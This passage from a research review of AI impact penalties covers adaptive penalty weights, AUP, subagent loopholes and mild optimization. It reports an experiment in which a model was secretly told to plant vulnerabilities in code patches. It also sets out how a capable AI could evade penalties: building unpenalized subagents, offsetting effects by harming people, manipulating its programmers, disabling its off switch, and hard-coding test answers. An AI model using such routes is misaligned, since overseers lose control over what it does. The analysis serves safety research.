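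new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the action caused, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, each harmless action lowers λ by 0.015 and each fully harmful one raises it by 0.285. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one fully harmful one, which gives the target of one in twenty.

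Overman and Bayati proved that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the AI always chooses the default action. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.3, the extra term after 300 actions is about 0.014. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the AI faces. It requires a default action that never causes harm, a penalty above zero for every other action, and an observation of the harm after each step, although noise and short delays loosen the bound only modestly.

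Shah's flat penalty would meet these conditions too, since a high enough λ makes the AI choose inaction. The theorem limits harm but doesn't guarantee any useful work, so the evidence for usefulness has to come from experiments. The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability, served as the default.

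| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method controlled harm well but made the AI much less useful. Without a penalty, the AI solved 17 percentage points more issues than the default patches did, but with the 5% target that gain fell to 2.3 points. The size of the loss depends on the overseers. If they score a sabotaged patch almost the same as the default, λ has to be high to block it, and a high λ also blocks good patches. The penalty also counts differences in both directions, so it applies even to a patch that looks cleaner than the default.

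Agents lost less reward in two text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as deception and theft. With a 15% target in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut violations from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward.

Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable penalty weight with AUP at a fixed λ, in a gridworld where the animals that an agent might harm are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step summer run, the fixed weight led to more harm (88 against 61) and longer waits. In winter it led to less harm (19 against 55), but the agent once stood still for 33 steps and visited about half as many cells. Over longer runs with similar rates of harmful steps, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with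 the fixed one. This is a real advantage, because a fixed λ suits only one level of danger.

However, the rule keeps lowering λ until something goes wrong. It automates the procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein warned about, using harm as the signal to raise λ again. That may be acceptable for a bad patch that someone can repair, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Designers who use it also have to define harm and choose a safe default. In Shah's terms, the method gives up objectivity and accepts a chosen rate of harm instead of ruling harm out.

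### Putting safety ahead of the task

Designers could rank low impact above task reward instead of trading one against the other. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for an AI meant to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it and shut it down. The AI's five objectives, in order of priority, are deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The fourth objective measures impact with a version of AUP for agents that are unsure about the state of the world.

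The ranking is still a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. If the task's utility lies between −B and B, the penalty for any impact that matters has to exceed 2B, the largest possible gain. For example, if B is 1 and the smallest impact that matters is 0.01, impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. This ratio plays the same role as λ. Under a ranking, designers make it very large, so they don't have to search for a narrow range, but the AI becomes more cautious. They still have to set the gaps by hand, and Nayebi lists automatic calibration as future work.

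Useful work then depends on human approval. In Nayebi's one-round model, the best policy is always to propose an action and wait for a person's answer, which incurs no impact penalty. The proof that people benefit overall assumes that the person switches the AI off whenever the proposed action looks worse than shutdown. The person therefore supplies the value judgments that an objective impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

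*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also limits harm first and lets the AI pursue its objective only within that limit. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who put the task first and reduce side effects only if the resulting loss in performance stays within a set allowance. Putting the task first protects usefulness, but it leaves side effects in place whenever avoiding them would reduce performance by more than the allowance.

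### Low-impact AIs in a fast-changing world

Christiano doubts that low impact is the right aim for the most important jobs. People will want AI to help them negotiate and enforce agreements about dangerous technology, improve institutions and build better-aligned AI. Christiano expects the main danger to be gradual, with AI making the world change faster and become more complicated until people who rely on AI to keep up lose the ability to choose where they are going. An AI that helped them through this would also change a great deal, and Christiano sees no sense in which the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than the intended ones. Low impact would suit a world that had agreed not to transform itself with AI and was worried about doing so by accident, a situation Christiano finds coherent but unlikely.

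Turner replied that if each AI could push the world only a small distance, the whole process might slow down, provided that many AIs together didn't exceed the sum of their individual limits. Low-impact AIs might also answer technical questions, including how to align AI. Turner acknowledged that using those answers would not seem to be low-impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein had already looked for ways to get large benefits from AIs of this kind. Designers can often specify the good effect they want and exempt it from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. The impact measure compares only worlds in which people later announce that the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, this happens by luck one time in a thousand. The AI may therefore give excellent advice, as long as the resulting world resembles one in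 which the random process happened to pick the best stock.

Their most ambitious example is an asteroid heading for Earth that a laser could deflect. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off, and in those worlds she should give the correct x-coordinate and otherwise have a low impact. The laser misses without Bob's y-coordinate, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing. Bob has the same objective with the roles reversed. In fact both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The penalty still discourages Alice from hiding something dangerous in her coordinate, because that would count as impact even in the worlds without Bob.

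The scheme works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on. A robot that could see Bob at work would still have to act as if Bob were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to invent complicated explanations and behave unpredictably. They considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other is off, then apply it everywhere. But an AI could learn the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which also fits those worlds, and they found no easy way to exclude such concepts. The scheme suits a job that people can specify in advance and divide into parts that do nothing on their own. Negotiating agreements in a fast-changing world requires an AI to notice what everyone else is doing, so the scheme doesn't answer Christiano's objection.

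Turner has since come to broadly share the pessimism about using impact measures in practice. Turner sees no good account of how they would scale to AI that matches people in general ability, or of how to get every developer to deploy only low-impact systems. Shah once imagined a plan where developers tell a human-level AI to pursue one goal without changing its ability to pursue several others. Turner called this reasonable as plans go, but was not optimistic about it. Turner still defends the research, which kept producing surprising results in SafeLife and led to a formal theory of why AIs with many different goals would seek power.

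## Can a capable AI satisfy the penalty and still do harm?

Adding an impact penalty changes what an AI searches for, but not how hard it searches. If the best plan for a task has a high impact score, the best plan under the penalty may be nearly the same one, altered in some odd way so that the formula misses its impact. Yudkowsky, on Arbital, calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbor. The more a perfect penalty would restrict the AI, the more the AI gains from finding a gap in an imperfect one. People can't close all the gaps in advance, because a capable AI considers more plans than they can imagine and check.

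### Low scores with large effects

Yudkowsky considers a reasonable-sounding measure of impact, the expected distance between the world that results from the AI's plan and the world that would result if it did nothing. An AI that has to cure cancer while keeping this distance small would have a reason to kill enough people to hold the death rate constant, because that brings the world closer to the baseline. This is worse than a penalty that fails to prevent harm, since an AI that only wanted to cure cancer would have no reason to kill anyone.

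Keeping the rest of the world on its expected course can be just as dangerous. The AI could alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies in its expected state. If the AI expects more than one task, it could use the first to secretly build a weather-control system, so that its later actions disturb the weather less. It would also gain from steering its programmers towards lower-impact tasks or persuading them to exempt more consequences from the penalty.

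In chaotic systems, an impact penalty gives the AI too much freedom. The butterfly effects of even minor actions already push the penalty to its maximum, so the AI incurs no extra penalty for deliberately causing a hurricane.

A weak AI can't carry out any of these plans, so a measure might pass every test during development and fail later. As its model of the world improves, an AI foresees effects it used to miss and starts to consider very unlikely scenarios with enormous impact. It also discovers new ways of offsetting, such as editing people's brains so they don't notice a change. Yudkowsky warns that the failure may appear only when the AI is too intelligent for people to shut it down. The gridworld and SafeLife results can't rule this out, because those agents had only a few possible actions and nobody to manipulate.

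### Two AIs that each count as harmless

Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with a case that needs no exotic technology. Two AIs share a task, and if either stops, the other will do all of it. Each correctly assumes that the other is on, so it calculates that the world would end up almost the same without its own contribution. It therefore scores its impact as close to zero, even if together they transform the world. By contrast, Armstrong and Levinstein designed Alice and Bob to produce a large effect, deflecting an asteroid, by having each assume that the other was off.

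An AI could create this situation by building a backup during one task. The backup adds no impact at that point if the two AIs together take the same steps the first would have taken alone. When the next task arrives, each AI counts itself as harmless. Designers could make the AI count the backup's effect on later tasks, but minimizing impact across tasks would again give the AI a reason to control the weather and influence its programmers.

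### A subagent outside the penalty

Measures based on abilities have a related weakness involving subagents, which are agents that the first agent builds or sets in motion. Armstrong described this weakness in a series of posts in early 2020. In the earliest example, *Appendix*, a robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

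AUP's auxiliary goal in this world is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve that goal depends on its distance from a teleporter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ability is about 0.73 two moves away (0.9³, counting the teleport itself) and 0.81 one move away. AUP penalizes the difference. With a high enough λ, the robot behaves as intended, zigzagging down the corridor so that it is always two moves from the nearest teleporter and pressing the blue button without gaining power.

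Armstrong then lets the robot build a subagent from materials lying nearby:

1. The robot assembles the subagent in a neighboring square. Throughout, walking to the teleporter remains the robot's best way to reach the red button, so its measured ability stays the same and it pays no penalty.
2. The robot programs the subagent to get the blue button pressed, and to leave the robot's own ability unchanged where the penalty depends on it.
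3. The robot does nothing from then on. The stepwise baseline compares its latest action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero at every step.
4. The subagent enters a teleporter and goes to the blue button, with all the power that the penalty was meant to withhold.

If the reward requires the robot itself to be on the button, the subagent can disable it sufficiently and carry it there.

Projecting the comparison several steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) has the subagent commit to preserving the robot's ability to reach the red button for as long as the robot stays idle, so the projected futures match. The subagent is otherwise free to act.

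Under the plain inaction baseline, which compares against a world where the robot never acted, standing still no longer guarantees a zero penalty. The result then depends on whether the measure counts gains or losses. In a second gridworld, the robot starts eight squares from the red button, and a penalty on gains keeps it from moving any closer, so it must take a long detour to the blue button. A subagent can take the short route past the red button because the penalty covers only what the robot can do. This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", its position would add to the robot's own ability. The subagent must also not press the red button itself, since the robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. The penalty was supposed to stop the AI from gaining the power to do certain things, but with a subagent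 it only stops the two of them from doing those things.

A penalty on lost abilities is harder to evade. If the robot gives its only legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys its orders, but then it really has kept its ability to reach the button.

| Measure | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
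|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, counting losses | A subagent neutralizes the penalty | The penalty holds |
| AUP, counting gains | A subagent neutralizes the penalty | A subagent mostly neutralizes the penalty |

Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP's goal of limiting power more than they undermine relative reachability's goal of keeping options open. A version of relative reachability that also counted gains would share AUP's weakness. Krakovna had suspected that the stepwise baseline might be the whole cause and expected AUP to avoid the problem with a plain inaction baseline. Armstrong's second gridworld suggests that changing the baseline isn't enough. The plain inaction baseline also brings back the incentive to keep the death rate constant.

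AUP normally penalizes both gains and losses in the AI's ability to achieve many auxiliary goals, and Armstrong has not proved that a subagent could always satisfy so many constraints at once. The argument is that a human has already found ways around the penalty in simple cases, and a more capable AI would have many more actions to choose from. The AI also doesn't need to reduce the penalty to zero, because a subagent is worthwhile if it incurs a smaller penalty than doing the job directly.

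Including subagents in the formula would require a way to recognize them. A subagent could be as simple as a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The loophole also doesn't depend on a second agent. A robot that can lock its own steering can walk straight past the red button without being able to step onto it. Whenever a penalty depends on what an agent could do in the future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own options.

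### Checking that each action serves the goal

Turner had expected AUP to penalize building a powerful successor about as heavily as becoming one. But *Towards a New Impact Measure* already listed several ways to game the penalty. An agent might build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it observations that keep its measured abilities constant. The agent might also take early steps to cancel a later effect, delay an effect until the penalty no longer covers it, or hide the effect from people.

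In 2018, Turner answered this problem with a test called intent verification. The agent compares each small action with doing nothing, and it receives a penalty of 1.01 for any action that doesn't make its goal more attainable. Since the task can never be worth more than 1, no plan containing such an action can beat doing nothing. Killing people doesn't help cure cancer and controlling the weather doesn't help paint cars, so the test should rule out both.

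Armstrong objected that every cautious plan contains steps that hinder the goal. A coffee-making robot that avoids crushing a baby may lose time by doing so. Armstrong argued that if one divides a plan finely enough, the test can't be used to distinguish restraint from evasion. Turner replied that an action only has to be better than doing nothing, even if it isn't the best one available. Making one paperclip passes, even though making a thousand would serve the goal better.

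A commenter called Ofer raised a more damaging problem. The test measures how much of the goal an unrestricted agent could achieve after each action, and an unrestricted agent might start by seizing power. Suppose a paperclip takes five actions to make. The first action doesn't help an agent that is about to abandon the paperclip and seize power, so that action fails the test, while a step towards seizing power passes. The test would therefore block the harmless work and leave AUP's ordinary penalty to stop the power grab.

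Turner accepted that the test would block some harmless actions and thought it could be relaxed. Ofer answered with the example of a filter that accepts actions at random, which designers can make as strict or lenient as they like without ever making it useful. Turner still considered the test promising and left open how to tune it.

### Penalizing power over the agent's own goal

After reading Armstrong's teleporter example, Turner called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Later that February, Turner proposed a version of AUP without separate auxiliary goals. An agent usually wants power in order to pursue its own goal better, so the revised penalty measures that ability directly:

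penalty = λ · max(V(s′) − V(s″), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V is the most task reward the agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards. The current state is s, the action leads to s′, and doing nothing leads to s″. Q(s, ∅) is the most the agent can expect if it does nothing now and then acts as well as possible. The denominator is therefore the expected reward the agent loses by doing nothing for one turn. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from fading when changes in power are small in absolute terms. The penalty counts only gains in power and exempts reward collected on the current turn.

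Suppose an agent can collect 10 units of reward in total, or 9 if it does nothing this turn. If it collects one unit now, it has 9 left to collect, the same as after doing nothing, so the penalty is zero. If it instead spends the turn gaining power that lets it still collect all 10 later, the penalty is λ · (10 − 9)/(10 − 9), or λ.

This version deals with devices and subagents that hold some unrelated ability steady. To keep the new penalty at zero, such a subagent would have to stop the agent from getting better at its own goal, so the agent would have little reason to build it. The revision also did better in the off-switch gridworld. Turner found that the revised agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas an agent using a simple version of the original AUP did so at any λ up to 1.

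Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that exempting immediate reward is safe only if grabbing reward one step at a time is safe. Ofer noticed another loophole in the comparison with doing nothing, and Armstrong described to Turner how an agent could use it. Suppose a subagent takes ten turns to build. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if it is finished on time, but to start work immediately if the agent pauses and finishes it a turn late. At every stage, building and pausing lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the penalty stays at zero.

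Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent can defeat AUP by restricting its own future actions, but expected a fix because earlier flaws that critics had thought fatal had turned out to be design mistakes. That record justifies some optimism, but this flaw remained after all the other improvements.

The revision also gives up protection against everyday damage, since breaking a vase rarely makes an agent better at its own goal. In a discussion of Krakovna (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Turner gave stopping catastrophic power-seeking priority over preventing ordinary side effects. Krakovna's post describes a more dangerous version of the open-door problem with the stepwise baseline. If an agent is driving a car toward a pedestrian, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

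### Searching less hard

Demski's alternative, mild optimization, limits how hard the AI searches for solutions. An impact penalty still lets an AI use all its ability to optimize a slightly wrong formula, and Demski notes that a faulty penalty can make an AI less friendly than it would be without one, as in the cancer case. In an Arbital passage that Turner quotes, the goal is an AI that finds a way to paint one car pink with fairly low impact and then stops looking, instead of searching strange extremes for a tiny further reduction in impact.

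Demski finds one form of this, quantilization, theoretically more appealing than any impact measure. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might have produced. If that source proposes a disastrous loophole once in a million plans, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will choose it at most once in ten thousand, while a full optimizer will choose it every time if it scores highest.

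A mild optimizer may still cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a working low-impact AI would try hard to avoid causing one. Demski considers negligence a more tractable problem than an endless supply of loopholes. This seems right for an AI much better at planning than its designers, because loopholes become more dangerous as the AI searches harder. But a quantilizer needs a trustworthy source of plans, and it loses some usefulness by staying close to that source. Demski also warns that both mild optimization and low-impact AI may need a better understanding of what people want before anyone can rely on them.

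### If reward does not become the goal

All these arguments assume that the AI wants a high score on the formula. In 2022, Turner rejected that assumption for a common class of reinforcement learning methods, including PPO. These methods use reward to strengthen whatever patterns of thought and behavior led to it. If people reward a robot for putting trash away, it may come to care about putting trash away and not about the reward. Turner has since added notes to the earlier AUP posts, warning that they wrongly treat reward functions as specifying goals.

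If Turner is right, adding an impact penalty to the reward doesn't produce an AI that wants low impact. AUP's formal guarantees apply to an agent that maximizes the formula, and training may produce something else. Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's objections also lose some force, because a trained agent may never look for gaps in a formula it doesn't care about. The SafeLife agents learned with PPO, so their restraint may be better described as a set of habits than as a wish to minimize impact. The important questions are then which habits the penalty teaches and whether they persist in new situations.

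Loopholes can still do harm during training. If an agent happens to find a harmful plan that the formula doesn't count, the reward strengthens that behavior whether or not the agent has learned about the formula. Turner distinguishes this from seeking reward for its own sake, and observes that current language models often exploit badly specified tasks, such as by writing the expected answers to software tests into their code. Since 2022, Turner has also come to think direct reward-seeking is more likely, because language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

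According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disputed the original claim, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. Turner's argument also doesn't cover an AI that computes the formula whenever it chooses an action, as the planning agents in some of the gridworlds did. Overman and Bayati's method also applies its penalty when an action is chosen, but in their coding experiment the method chose among only three finished patches, which left little room to search for a loophole.
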